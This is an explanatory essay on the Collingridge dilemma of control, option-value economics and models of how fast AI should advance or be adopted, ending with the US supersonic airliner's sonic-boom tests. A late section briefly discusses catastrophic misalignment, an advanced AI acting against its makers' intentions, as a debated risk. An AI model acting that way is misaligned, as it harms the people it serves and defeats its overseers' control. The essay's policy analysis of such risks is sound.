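# The Control Dilemma and the Pace of AI Development

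## The dilemma of control and what it means to set a technology's pace

The dilemma of control, or Collingridge dilemma, is a claim about why societies struggle to control new technologies. While a technology is young, people could change it easily, but they know too little about its harms to say what to change. Once the harms are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. David Collingridge, a researcher in the Technology Policy Unit at Aston University in England, published the argument in 1980 in *The Social Control of Technology*. It became a standard reference in technology assessment (the organised study of a technology's likely effects to inform decisions about it), and writers on AI regulation now cite it often.

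The dilemma matters for any proposal to slow a technology down. If Collingridge was right, a society that acts early does so without knowing the technology's effects, but it loses its chance to act if it waits for evidence. The usual one-sentence version omits several assumptions, as well as the remedy that takes up much of Collingridge's work.

### The argument in steps

Collingridge began with two conditions for avoiding a technology's unwanted effects. People must know that the technology has, or will have, harmful effects, and they must be able to change it so as to avoid them. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recast the reasoning that follows as a formal dilemma. With one unstated step written in, it runs like this:

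1. A society can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if it knows about them and is able to change the technology.
2. Early in a technology's life, nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. This is the information problem.
3. By the time the effects are apparent, changing the technology has become costly and slow. This is the power problem.
4. There is no period in between when people know enough and can still change the technology cheaply.
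5. So control is difficult at every stage.

Collingridge used the car to illustrate the dilemma. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but they could not have foreseen air pollution, lead in petrol or the demand for non-renewable fuel. Decades later those effects were obvious, but change had become very hard.

Line 4 is the unstated step, and the conclusion does not follow without it. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, remark that Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. Croy addresses the same gap, arguing that many technologies fall between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, and that people can predict their effects to varying degrees. Anyone thinking about electric cars in 1990 could forecast much more than anyone thinking about petrol cars in 1908. Collingridge's own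 conclusion was also milder than its reputation. He called control "difficult, and not rarely impossible", which leaves room for success.

The information problem rests on the assumption that knowledge of a technology's effects grows as the technology matures. The legal scholar Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, explains why it might. Designs are fluid at the start, and effects show only after firms have built products and sold them at scale and people have adjusted their behaviour around them. On this account knowledge comes from use, so a society that keeps a technology out of all use may learn little while it waits. Learning also stalls when the technology changes. Parson observes that ignorance about complex systems is greatest just after a major innovation, and eases when a design stays stable long enough for operators to gain experience with it. A technology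 that its makers overhaul every few months could remain as poorly understood as an early one while its users come to depend on it as heavily as on any mature one.

The power problem comes from entrenchment. Once other technologies, investments, habits and interests have adjusted to a technology, it is hard to change. Croy stresses the technical side, which is that engineers who change one developed technology must also change many others that depend on it. Parson stresses the political side, since a widely used product has makers and customers who want it to continue. The problem may be worse where harm spreads quickly through a connected system, such as a market full of traders using the same flawed automated tool. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that a late intervention in such a system may not work at all, even with full information.

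### The remedy

Most people who cite the dilemma of control don't discuss the rest of Collingridge's argument. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, reviewed how writers on responsible innovation (an approach that asks researchers and funders to anticipate effects and change course in response) had used his work, and found many citations but little engagement with his arguments. This also happens elsewhere. For example, *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) names flexible regulation and early prediction of the futures a technology might bring as two ways out of the dilemma, although Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless.

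The reason was philosophical. Collingridge followed Karl Popper in holding that people are always fallible and can never show in advance that a decision is right. Someone choosing among young technologies cannot even list all the possible outcomes, let alone attach probabilities to them, so the standard methods for deciding under risk have nothing to work on. Collingridge called this deciding under ignorance. The sensible course is then to expect mistakes, and to choose technologies whose mistakes people can find and correct cheaply. Several terms fill this out:

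- *Corrigibility* is the ease with which people can find and correct a mistaken decision about a technology. In a highly corrigible decision the mistake comes to light quickly, does little damage and costs little to undo.
- *Control cost* is the cost of applying a remedy once a decision proves mistaken. Where nobody can estimate it beforehand, Collingridge preferred options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if the option has to go.
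- *Flexibility* means keeping other options open. A system of many small units is more flexible than one with a few very large units, and usually gives up some economies of scale in exchange.
- *Insensitivity to error* describes a technology for which a wrong choice hardly matters: people discover and remedy the error quickly, and the final result is almost as good as the right choice would have given.

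All of this depends on monitoring, by which Collingridge meant continuous scrutiny of a decision's real consequences to find error. Keeping a technology corrigible also costs money. This expense differs from control cost as defined above, although one passage that Croy quotes conflates the two.

Collingridge named four warning signs that a technology has very little of any of these qualities: long lead times, large units, high capital cost and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, system-built high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the US space shuttle. Such projects may be cheap per unit of output once they are running, but if building them was a mistake, the same features make it slow and expensive to correct.

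Planners can persuade themselves to build inflexible systems through what Collingridge called the hedging circle. In the main example, energy, planners want above all to avoid a shortage, so they forecast generous growth in demand and build more large power stations. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more electricity, so demand grows as forecast and the forecast looks sound. Expansion then seems safer than energy efficiency or small local generators, even though the planners' own precaution helped create the demand that justified it.

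In Collingridge's account, competition between firms, countries or regional blocs makes a technology harder to control. The rivals come to take one line of development for granted and compete to perfect it, so alternatives disappear and influential people stop questioning the direction. People commonly expect competition to produce variety instead. Genus and Stirling explain the mechanism but don't measure how often it operates, so it is best treated as a hypothesis to check case by case.

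### Objections

Croy's main objection is that nobody can tell early on how much corrigibility to build into a technology. That depends on the cost of monitoring, the damage an error does and the time correction takes. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, because nobody foresaw the pollution or had the means to measure it. The remedy therefore seems to need the foresight that Collingridge had ruled out. Collingridge argued in the later book *Critical Decision Making* (1982) that one can judge flexibility from the system itself, without knowing how it will interact with its surroundings. Croy is not persuaded, because the mistakes may turn out to be rare or trivial, making the flexibility a waste, and because a rigid approach may be more reasonable when a problem is pressing, as in the search for an AIDS treatment.

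Both positions have some merit. A planner can see before construction starts that one large dam will take longer to build, and cost more to abandon, than a string of small ones. The planner can use these warning signs to rank options without a forecast, but needs some estimate of the likely harm to decide how much extra to pay for the more corrigible option. Croy's amendment seems right: developers should always include some corrigible options among those they pursue, but need not make every technology corrigible. Liebert and Schmidt similarly worry that anyone who applied Collingridge's criteria strictly might develop no new technologies.

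Genus and Stirling collect a different set of criticisms, mostly about politics. Some critics accuse Collingridge of treating technology and society as separate things, with society controlling technology from outside. Collingridge replied in 1985 that the story of technology obviously includes its social and institutional side. Collingridge also wanted the people affected by a technology to share in decisions, but did not explain how to identify them or how they would gain influence against powerful interests. Finally, Collingridge's preference for small steps is a poor fit for problems such as climate change that seem to demand fast and large ones. This last criticism is the hardest to answer for a technology that moves quickly, because trial and error works only if people survive the errors and have time to notice them.

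Nordmann (2010), in *A forensics of wishing*, objects to the idea of solving the dilemma. Looking for the right moment to intervene presupposes that people can choose a future now and build it as planned. Nordmann thinks they can only try something, observe the results and adjust. This view is closer to Collingridge's than it first appears, and Nordmann acknowledges that Collingridge wanted continuing control and put no hope in better forecasts.

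### What pacing means

Croy points out that slow development is one way to achieve corrigibility. Developers who move in small steps make fewer mistakes in a given period, and everyone has longer to react to the ones they do make.

*Pacing* means deliberately setting the rate at which a technology's capabilities advance. The term became common in the AI debate in 2026. That July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The signatories say these tools do not yet exist. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, went further and proposed slowing down. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical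 progress". Under his proposal, companies would keep improving their models, but at a rate that leaves time to make them safe and to let outsiders check them.

A ban forbids an activity altogether, while a moratorium stops it for a fixed time or until stated conditions hold, so a moratorium can be used for pacing, though it is a blunt tool. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of Matthijs Maas's work on global AI governance, credits bans and "red lines" with a relatively good historical record but notes that their drafters must specify the harm they want to avoid. Keeping AI out of nuclear command and control is specific enough to have attracted some support. Pacing a technology may avoid part of that difficulty, but it requires a measure of capability and a way to judge when capability is rising too fast.

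Regulating how AI is used does not change how fast it advances. For example, a law that stops employers from screening job applicants with AI does not directly slow the development of the next model.

The *pacing problem* is the tendency of law and institutions to change more slowly than technology. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes it as a second difficulty that compounds the dilemma of control. Despite its name, the pacing problem is separate from setting a technology's pace, because a parliament could ease it by legislating faster, without changing how fast the technology develops.

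The definition of pacing refers to capability, which is what the best existing systems can do. Capability can advance at a different speed from deployment, the spread of systems into use, and entrenchment comes mostly from deployment. Parson describes environmental regulators as trying to control products that are already in use at scale and already have defenders. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) describes the same danger in the continuous deployment of AI in critical infrastructure, where people may recognise the harm only after it is serious. If a government slowed the improvement of AI models but not their spread, hospitals and banks could still become unable to do without them. A laboratory that keeps a powerful system in-house creates far fewer dependants, but it may still create some entrenchment, since investors, specialised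 infrastructure and rivals can lock in a line of development before there is any product.

Slowing the growth of AI capability while use continues is attractive because people learn about systems by using them, and the systems would stay the same long enough to study. However, people would also continue to become dependent on them. According to Liebert and Schmidt, Collingridge presupposed that science is much easier to control than the market, which would make the pace of capability easier to set than the pace of use. It is unclear whether this holds when the science takes place inside competing companies.

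### Parson's two tests

Collingridge tied knowledge and control to a technology's age. Parson treats them as two conditions that vary with the risk rather than with the technology's age. *Knowledge conditions* hold when people understand what a risk is, which activities drive it and through what mechanism, well enough to choose a response. *Control conditions* hold when someone has the technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support to carry out that response.

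Parson reviewed roughly four decades of regulation, mainly of the environment, health and safety, and identified three types of risk that societies had managed fairly well and three that they had struggled with most.

| Type of risk | Knowledge conditions | Control conditions | Parson's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Managed well:* new technology, familiar mechanism of harm | Good: regulators can measure the flows of material or energy | Adequate: known legal tools exist, though they arrive late | Combustion pollutants, production wastes |
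| *Managed well:* precaution built into equipment and routines | Weak: failures are rare and complex | Strong: few facilities or standard designs, competent operators, little opposition to strict safety | Civil nuclear power, civil aviation |
| *Managed well:* extreme risks from research itself | Very weak: experts disagree on whether the risk is real | Very strong: public funders and a small research community | Recombinant DNA, work on more transmissible viruses, particle colliders |
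| *Hard to manage:* newly identified mechanism of harm | Weak at first, and open to dispute | Weak: the product is already in wide use | Smog, ozone depletion, acid rain |
| *Hard to manage:* harm that depends on social or political responses | Weak: people's reactions are hard to foresee | Weak: control has to reach many scattered users | Smartphones, climate engineering, genetic enhancement |
| *Hard to manage:* weakly defined technologies | Weak: one name covers many mechanisms | Weak: rules miss their target or are easy to evade | Synthetic biology, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence |

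The top row responds directly to the information problem. Collingridge assumed that people who do not understand a new technology will not understand its risks either, but a new technology may cause a familiar kind of harm. As Parson puts it, "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements". Regulators often fail in their first one or two attempts to control this kind of risk. As the pollution grows and engineers demonstrate ways to reduce it, the case for control becomes easier to win, and the rules catch up. Parson counts this as success only if the environment does not suffer a sudden or irreversible collapse in the meantime.

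Nuclear power is the more surprising example, since Collingridge thought it showed the dilemma at its strongest. Parson's evidence is the death toll. Projected radiation deaths among the public are zero for the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and round to zero for Fukushima in 2011, where the evacuation led to about fifty deaths. Chernobyl killed roughly 35 people soon after the accident, with about 4,000 later cancer deaths projected. Coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in the United States in 2010, so three Chernobyls a year would have killed fewer people. The comparison uses the lower of two United Nations estimates for Chernobyl (the earlier one was 10,000), and Parson concedes that a few decades without a worse disaster may be too short a test for such rare events. A good safety record also doesn't address Collingridge's complaint that a decision to build is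 expensive to reverse, but it does show that redundant safeguards can make up for poor knowledge in an inflexible technology.

Parson is least sure about the research cases. Scientists paused or assessed recombinant DNA and collider research before going ahead, and nothing terrible happened. The US funding moratorium on the virus research was still in force when Parson wrote. The record could be evidence of responsible management, or the assessments could have been ritual and the outcome luck. With so little known, the outcome alone is not enough to tell which reading is correct.

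Parson concludes that, among the hard cases, a new mechanism of harm predicts difficulty and delay better than a new technology does. In the 1970s, for example, chemists threatened established products when they found that chlorofluorocarbons, already in large-scale use, could destroy stratospheric ozone. In such disputes, honest scientific doubt mixes with advocacy by the industries at risk, and a response may need legal powers that no agency yet has. When harms depend on people's reactions, behaviour can undo a technical fix. Drivers with more efficient cars, for instance, drive further and give back up to a third of the fuel saved. Weakly defined technologies are hard to regulate effectively, as when researchers worked around clumsy legislative attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research.

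The two tests overlap because interests that weaken control can also weaken knowledge. Parson cites work on fisheries by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who argued that political pressure leads officials to resolve scientific uncertainty in favour of bigger catches. Parson also warns that the six types are not a full taxonomy and that the boundaries between them are unclear, so a case may belong to more than one.

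Parson argues that where both conditions are weak and waiting is dangerous, governments should act earlier and more broadly than firm evidence supports, and restrict research if necessary. Regulators could tighten or loosen the rules as they learn, which applies the idea of corrigibility to regulation. This approach would also move power from elected bodies to technical agencies, and Parson grants that this raises serious questions of accountability and democratic legitimacy.

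## When waiting is worth its cost

For the hardest risks, Parson advises restricting a technology early and adjusting the rules later. While a society waits, it goes without any benefits the technology would have brought. Economists have studied when waiting is worth that loss since the 1970s, and since 2023 several have applied the same reasoning to AI. They disagree, largely because they make different assumptions about how people find out that a technology is dangerous.

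### Option value

The theory began with decisions about land use. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed the choice between preserving a redwood forest and opening it to logging, and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Nobody knows how much people will value the forest in future. A planner who preserves it this year can still sell the timber next year, after learning more, but an ancient forest does not grow back within any useful time once it is felled. A planner who compares only the average benefits of the two uses ignores this asymmetry and will fell too many forests. *Option value* is what the planner gains by keeping the choice open until more is known.

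The same reasoning applies to a technology. Suppose one yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods but has a 10% chance of doing permanent damage worth 250 if adopted. Adopting it now is worth 20 − 25 = −5. If people wait one period and learn whether it is harmful, they adopt it only if it is safe and collect the second period's benefit, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

This result assumes that people learn something by waiting and that they cannot easily withdraw a harmful technology. If they learn nothing, late adoption is worth 10 − 25 = −15, and the best choice is never to adopt. If they can withdraw a harmful technology after one period and lose only 20 by doing so, they should adopt it immediately. They gain 10 in the first period and an expected 9 in the second, minus an expected loss of 2 from the 10% chance of having to withdraw it, for a total of 17.

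| Situation | Adopt now | Wait one period | Never adopt | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm is permanent, waiting reveals the truth | −5 | 9 | 0 | Wait |
| Harm is permanent, waiting teaches nothing | −5 | −15 | 0 | Never adopt |
| People learn the truth after one period and can withdraw for 20 | 17 | 9 | 0 | Adopt now |

Delay is worthwhile when harm is irreversible and the delay produces knowledge, and it can be worthwhile even when the danger is small. With permanent harm and full learning, adopting now is better than waiting only if the probability of harm is below about 4.2%. A planner who considered only "now or never" would adopt at any probability below 8%. Between those two figures, adopting now is beneficial on average, but waiting is better.

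The value of waiting depends as much on the quality of what people learn as on how long they wait. At a 6% chance of harm, adopting now is worth 5 and waiting for certain knowledge is worth 9.4. If waiting might not settle the question, it is the better choice only when its chance of doing so exceeds about 53%. A pause without a research programme may fail this test, which is why how people would have used a pause became an issue in the AI debate of 2023.

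Reversibility is also a matter of degree. In the last row of the table, adopting now remains the better choice until the cost of withdrawal passes 100. Entrenchment raises this cost over time, so a decision that looks easy to reverse at first may become harder to reverse later. In these terms, corrigibility means that the cost of withdrawal is low and stays low.

### When the prospect of learning favours speed

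Better science in the future does not always call for more caution today, as Larry Epstein showed in 1980. The withdrawable technology in the example shows why. If nobody will discover whether it is harmful until it is too late, leaving it in place is worth −5, as before, and withdrawing it after one period without knowing is worth 10 − 20 = −10. The best choice is then never to adopt it. If people instead expect to learn the truth after one period, adopting now is worth 17 and becomes the best choice.

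Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich (2000) modeled a more gradual problem, in which consumption today adds to a stock of pollution whose damage is uncertain. Better information later would let people respond well to whatever they discover, so they have less need to hold back now. But people who dislike uncertainty about their future also have a reason to keep something in reserve, a motive economists call prudence. In this model, scientific progress justifies consuming less today only if prudence is more than twice as strong as ordinary risk aversion. With the utility functions economists use most often, that means a coefficient of relative risk aversion below 1. Economists commonly assume 1 or higher, and above 1 the prospect of better science is a reason to consume more now. Irreversibility is a reason to consume less now, as it was a reason for caution with the forest.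 So the prospect of knowing more soon supports delay only when combined with a claim about what people couldn't undo.

### How fast to adopt AI

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or adopt a new one whose productivity grows faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology is open to disastrous misuse, but each year without a disaster makes people more confident that it isn't. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that adopted the new technology cannot switch back.

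Under these assumptions, the best adoption path is gradual, typically starting slowly and speeding up as confidence grows. Faster growth in the technology's productivity can also make slower adoption better, because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage is proportional to productivity. A technology that improves quickly therefore becomes dangerous quickly, and if the damage is large enough, it is better to learn more about the technology before much of the economy relies on it.

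Without intervention, firms adopt AI too fast because other people bear part of the damage. A single tax on all users helps, but it generally can't produce the best adoption path because the damage differs between sectors. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports a tentative conclusion that policy should slow deployment, tax machine learning, and restrict its use in particular sectors.

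In this model, society learns about harms at the same rate however widely firms use the technology, so it loses no information by holding back. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, instead assumes that regulators learn about harms by watching real adoption. Faster adoption is then generally better, because people can discover problems and react to them sooner. The case is stronger if adoption is reversible. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary from the journal *Economic Policy*, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment.

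The models can't settle the dispute because it depends on where evidence about AI comes from and how hard it is to switch back after adopting it. Acemoglu and Lensman are right if evidence accumulates even without adoption and switching back is hard, while Gans is right if evidence comes from use and switching back is easy. A school that finds a chatbot is damaging its pupils' writing can stop using it next term, but a bank that has rebuilt its operations around AI and let the old staff go can't switch back as easily. Both models concern adoption, so their results have little direct bearing on how fast the capabilities of new systems should grow.

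### Growth against extinction

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how long a society should keep using AI that makes it richer but might destroy it. In the simplest version, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of human extinction. Society can switch the AI off at any time, which ends both the growth and the risk.

The planner decides when to stop by comparing the gain from one more year with the danger. Annual growth is ten times the annual risk, so the planner should continue as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption. Jones starts with a value of about six. As people grow richer, extra goods matter less to them and staying alive matters more, so this value rises, and the planner stops when it reaches ten.

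It climbs at a rate that depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which the coefficient of relative risk aversion measures. At a coefficient of 1, the planner runs AI for 40 years, consumption rises about 55-fold, and there is a one-in-three chance that humanity dies out along the way. At a coefficient of 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a cumulative risk of about 4%. Economists consider both coefficients reasonable, so a disagreement about the value of extra consumption, which has nothing to do with AI, can change the extinction risk the planner accepts from about 4% to about 33%.

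Jones also considers AI that reduces ordinary deaths, and in that case the tolerable risk of extinction is much higher. Extra years of life, unlike extra goods, do not quickly lose their value as people gain more of them, and they can be compared directly with the years of life that extinction would take away.

In the basic model, the planner knows the risk from the start and so learns nothing by waiting, and stopping does not make AI safer. Houlden (2024), in *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, added safety progress during a pause and growth from sources other than AI. An August 2025 correction to the extension's code showed that pausing is optimal in some settings, which the original calculation had missed. Delay is more attractive when it can reduce the danger, as it can in Bostrom's models.

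### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom spent much of the past two decades arguing that preventing human extinction should be a global priority. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) therefore surprised many readers by finding that accepting a high risk of extinction is often worth it. Superintelligence here means AI far beyond human ability, and AGI (artificial general intelligence) means the level of capability that leads to it, though Bostrom does not distinguish sharply between them.

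In this argument, AI is like surgery for a fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that served human interests might cure most of what kills them. Suppose people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that they would have about 1,400 if medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching immediately would then give them a higher life expectancy than never launching, as long as the chance that AI kills everyone is below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42. If AI added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33%.

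The next model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. About 2.5% of people die each year during the wait. These deaths count against waiting only if a launch would have succeeded, since a failed launch would have killed everyone anyway. The best time to launch is when the yearly fall in risk no longer outweighs these deaths, with a small allowance for mortality after a successful launch. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, Bostrom's formula puts the best time to launch at the point when the risk has fallen to about 19%. If research removes half of it each year, the figure is about 3%.

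Bostrom's tables give the best delay for many combinations. The selection below shows each result without discounting, then with future years of life discounted at 3% a year.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now / now | Now / now | Now / never | Now / never |
| 1% | Now / now | Now / now | Now / 29 years | 14 years / 76 years |
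| 10% | Now / now | 8 months / 2.6 years | 9.4 years / 11.3 years | 13.8 years / 15.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months / 8 months | 2.6 years / 2.6 years | 3.9 years / 3.9 years | 4.6 years / 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months / 8 months | 1.3 years / 1.3 years | 1.7 years / 1.7 years | 1.9 years / 1.9 years |

Delays are short when research is fast, because the work is soon finished. Without discounting, they are usually short when research is very slow too, because waiting achieves little. Bostrom concludes that changes such as discounting shift the results without overturning them. That is fair when research removes at least 10% of the risk each year. When research achieves nothing, a 3% discount rate changes the answer from "now" to "never" for a system with a 50% chance of killing everyone, and assuming that life after AGI is twice as good changes it back to "now". In that case, the results give little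 guidance to anyone unsure about these two numbers.

In most of these models, like Jones's, delay makes the technology safer without revealing whether it was dangerous. This added safety is a second reason waiting can be worthwhile. In the earlier worked example, if one period of work cut the probability of harm from 10% to 1%, waiting would be worth 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 even though nobody learned the truth. In a later model, Bostrom also lets developers learn about the risk by testing a finished system each time research has cut its risk by a fifth. More dangerous systems fail these tests more often. The best plan is then to launch after good results and hold back after bad ones, which does better than any date fixed in advance. The tests can separate a terrible system from a passable one, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

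Bostrom advises reaching AGI quickly and then pausing before deploying it widely, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He recommends the pause because he expects a "safety windfall" once researchers have the real system to study. His model assumes that research removes risk at 70% a year for the first few months and at 25% a year for the year after, cutting the risk roughly in half within sixteen months. In one scenario, where AGI is five years away and the initial risk is 20%, the best plan would be to build AGI at once, if that were possible, and then pause for those sixteen months.

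This plan is close to the opposite of slowing the growth of capability, and it rests on two weak assumptions. The first is that the windfall will arrive, for which Bostrom offers reasons but no measurements. The second is that a developer can pause while rivals continue, though Bostrom estimates that the leader is only a few months ahead.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could do harm. It might come too early and discredit later pauses, or push development into secret military programmes. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, capability might jump when it ended. A temporary halt might also become a permanent ban. The simple models leave out these harms, each of which would make waiting less worthwhile.

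### Replies to Bostrom

Most critics object to what Bostrom's calculation counts, which is only people alive today, and mainly the length and quality of their lives. Jan Kulveit, in the online discussion of the paper, objects that existing people also want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end and want to live in a world they understand. Another commenter argues that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answers that he isolates one part of a larger moral view to see what follows from it, and does not claim that this part alone should decide the matter.

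The participants also disagree about whether people care about the distant future. One side points to falling birth rates and to a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not judge human extinction uniquely bad when asked without qualification. The other side cites planning for nuclear waste and climate change. None of this evidence shows how much of their own lifespan people would risk on either view.

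In 2003 Bostrom argued that, if future generations count, even very long delays could be right when they lower the risk of extinction. In the worked example, counting more victims raises the figure for harm. If it rises from 250 to 2,500, adopting now is better than waiting only when the probability of harm is below 0.4%.

Averages cause a further problem. Bostrom notes that the "probability of doom" can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 97% of people would pass the first test as long as the remaining 3% lived for 1,400 years. Few people would accept that trade on behalf of others, and Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, asks who is entitled to. He thinks building superintelligence would require the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. Replying online to a similar complaint, Bostrom said that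 one can analyse a choice without settling who should make it. That is true for the patient in the surgery comparison, who hears the odds and then decides, but nobody has arranged for humanity to do the same.

Bostrom concedes that the results could change under one factual assumption, that people expect effective anti-ageing treatment without AGI. Far fewer people would then die because of the wait, and a 50-year delay might make sense. The paper gives no probability for this, although it affects the answer about as much as the rate of safety research does.

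### The objection that people learn only through use

All the arguments for delay assume that something useful happens during it. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, doubts that. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argues that societies become safer through trial and error, so the law should allow experiments by default and deal with problems as they appear. Holding a technology back until someone proves it safe keeps people from gaining the experience that would have shown them how to make it safe. He makes an exception for harm that is tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic.

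In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and to remain under human control. They consider precaution and advance risk analysis poorly suited to AI because its risks are hard to identify before deployment. They prefer *resilience*, which means preparing society to limit damage and recover from it, whatever its source.

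The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool was relying on a sign that doctors already suspected an infection. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns.

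These cases show that laboratory tests miss problems, which counts against a pause spent only in the laboratory, but not that learning requires general release. A trial in one hospital could have revealed the sepsis tool's flaws if staff had compared its alerts with what happened to patients. Narayanan and Kapoor say developers of self-driving cars learned this way over more than two decades, because safety limited how far they could scale up each round of testing. They also expect AI systems to have to prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone trusts them with major ones, which is a form of waiting even if no law requires it.

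The objection has less force when harm is irreversible. Suppose people could learn the truth about the technology in the worked example only by using it. Waiting would then be useless, but adopting the technology would still be worth −5, because people would learn the truth only by causing the permanent damage. The best choice would be never to adopt it. A small trial could make the technology worth pursuing. If a trial at a tenth of full scale revealed the truth and did a tenth of the damage, it would be worth 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 in the first period. Adding the expected 9 from adopting the technology in the second period only if it is safe gives a total of 7.5.

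In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) reach a similar policy with a different argument. A regulator first decides whether a developer may release an algorithm immediately or must test it in a restricted setting, then uses the results to approve or withdraw it. They find that this policy achieves the best outcome for society but a tax on expected harm would not, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe each developer's beliefs.

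Trials also have limits, because some harms appear only at full scale. A trial of chlorofluorocarbon spray cans in a single town would have revealed nothing about the ozone layer. Other harms can be as large in a small trial as at full scale. If a single copy of a harmful system could do the whole 250 of damage, as an escaped pathogen might, the same small trial would be worth 1 − 25 + 9 = −15. People have to learn about harms of that kind from something other than the dangerous system itself, such as theory, weaker systems or sealed experiments. Thierer's exception covers some of these harms, but the word "immediate" excludes permanent damage that is slow to appear.

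Narayanan and Kapoor mostly dispute that AI poses such a harm. They use the word "speculative" for the risk of catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its makers' intentions with disastrous results. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more observations resolved the question. They contrast it with nuclear war, where more observation would settle little.

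This distinction is useful, but it supports waiting at least as well as it supports going ahead. Option value is highest when research can settle the question, and the 10% in the worked example is a speculative risk in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. If a catastrophe would be permanent and we can get evidence about it, we have a reason to gather that evidence before going ahead. They want governments to make gathering evidence a major goal, but they reject restrictions based on the risk in the meantime.

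Their stronger point is that estimates of AI risk rest on no record of similar events and no precise model, and differ between forecasters by orders of magnitude. A threshold of 4.2%, or 97%, is of little practical use to someone whose estimate might be 0.1% or 50%. The same criticism applies to Jones and Bostrom, whose models assume that planners know the initial danger or can at least assign odds to it. Whatever the exact probabilities, the case for delay is still stronger when the harm would be permanent and when research is productive.

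In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that misuse does not fit their picture of slow adoption, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change how they work. They still oppose trying to keep powerful AI from most people, because they expect others to match the most advanced systems within months. But they accept that good evaluation before release could give defenders time to prepare. Such a delay reduces the severity of harm without changing its probability. If one period of preparation cut the damage in the worked example from 250 to 50, waiting would be worth 10 − 5 = 5, even if nobody had learned anything about the technology.

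## Technology assessment offices in the United States and Europe

From the 1970s, several legislatures tried to solve the information problem by setting up technology assessment offices, although Collingridge doubted that anyone could make the predictions this required. The best known, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), opened in 1974. It grew partly out of a dispute over a supersonic airliner whose main harms officials had known about for years.

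### The supersonic airliner

In June 1963 President Kennedy committed the federal government to developing a supersonic airliner. Britain and France had agreed the year before to build one, the Concorde, and the airline Pan American had just taken options on six of them. Heppenheimer (1999), in *The Space Shuttle Decision*, argues that no American company would have built such an aircraft with its own money. Kennedy wanted manufacturers to pay at least a quarter of the development cost. They objected, and the reviewers he appointed recommended that the government pay 90%.

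An aircraft flying faster than sound trails a shock wave along the ground, tens of miles wide and as long as the supersonic part of its route. People hear it as an explosion, called a sonic boom. Officials had studied this problem and engine noise since 1960, and Kennedy set targets for both in his proposal to Congress. He also named three dangers that might justify redirecting or ending the project: unsolvable technical problems, poor economics, and booms that disturbed the public too much. This was an early version of a *stage gate*, a point at which a project may continue only if it meets criteria set beforehand.

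The government then gathered good evidence on how people would react to sonic booms. In 1964 supersonic fighters flew over Oklahoma City eight times a day for months, while pollsters asked residents whether they could learn to live with the booms. In the first three months 90% said they could, but by the end 73% did. Nearly 5,000 people filed claims for damage such as cracked plaster. The test probably understated the problem, because the city had close ties to aviation, the flights came only by day, and an airliner's booms would have been stronger. After further tests in 1966, a researcher projected that about 65 million Americans could hear around ten booms a day once supersonic fleets were in full service.

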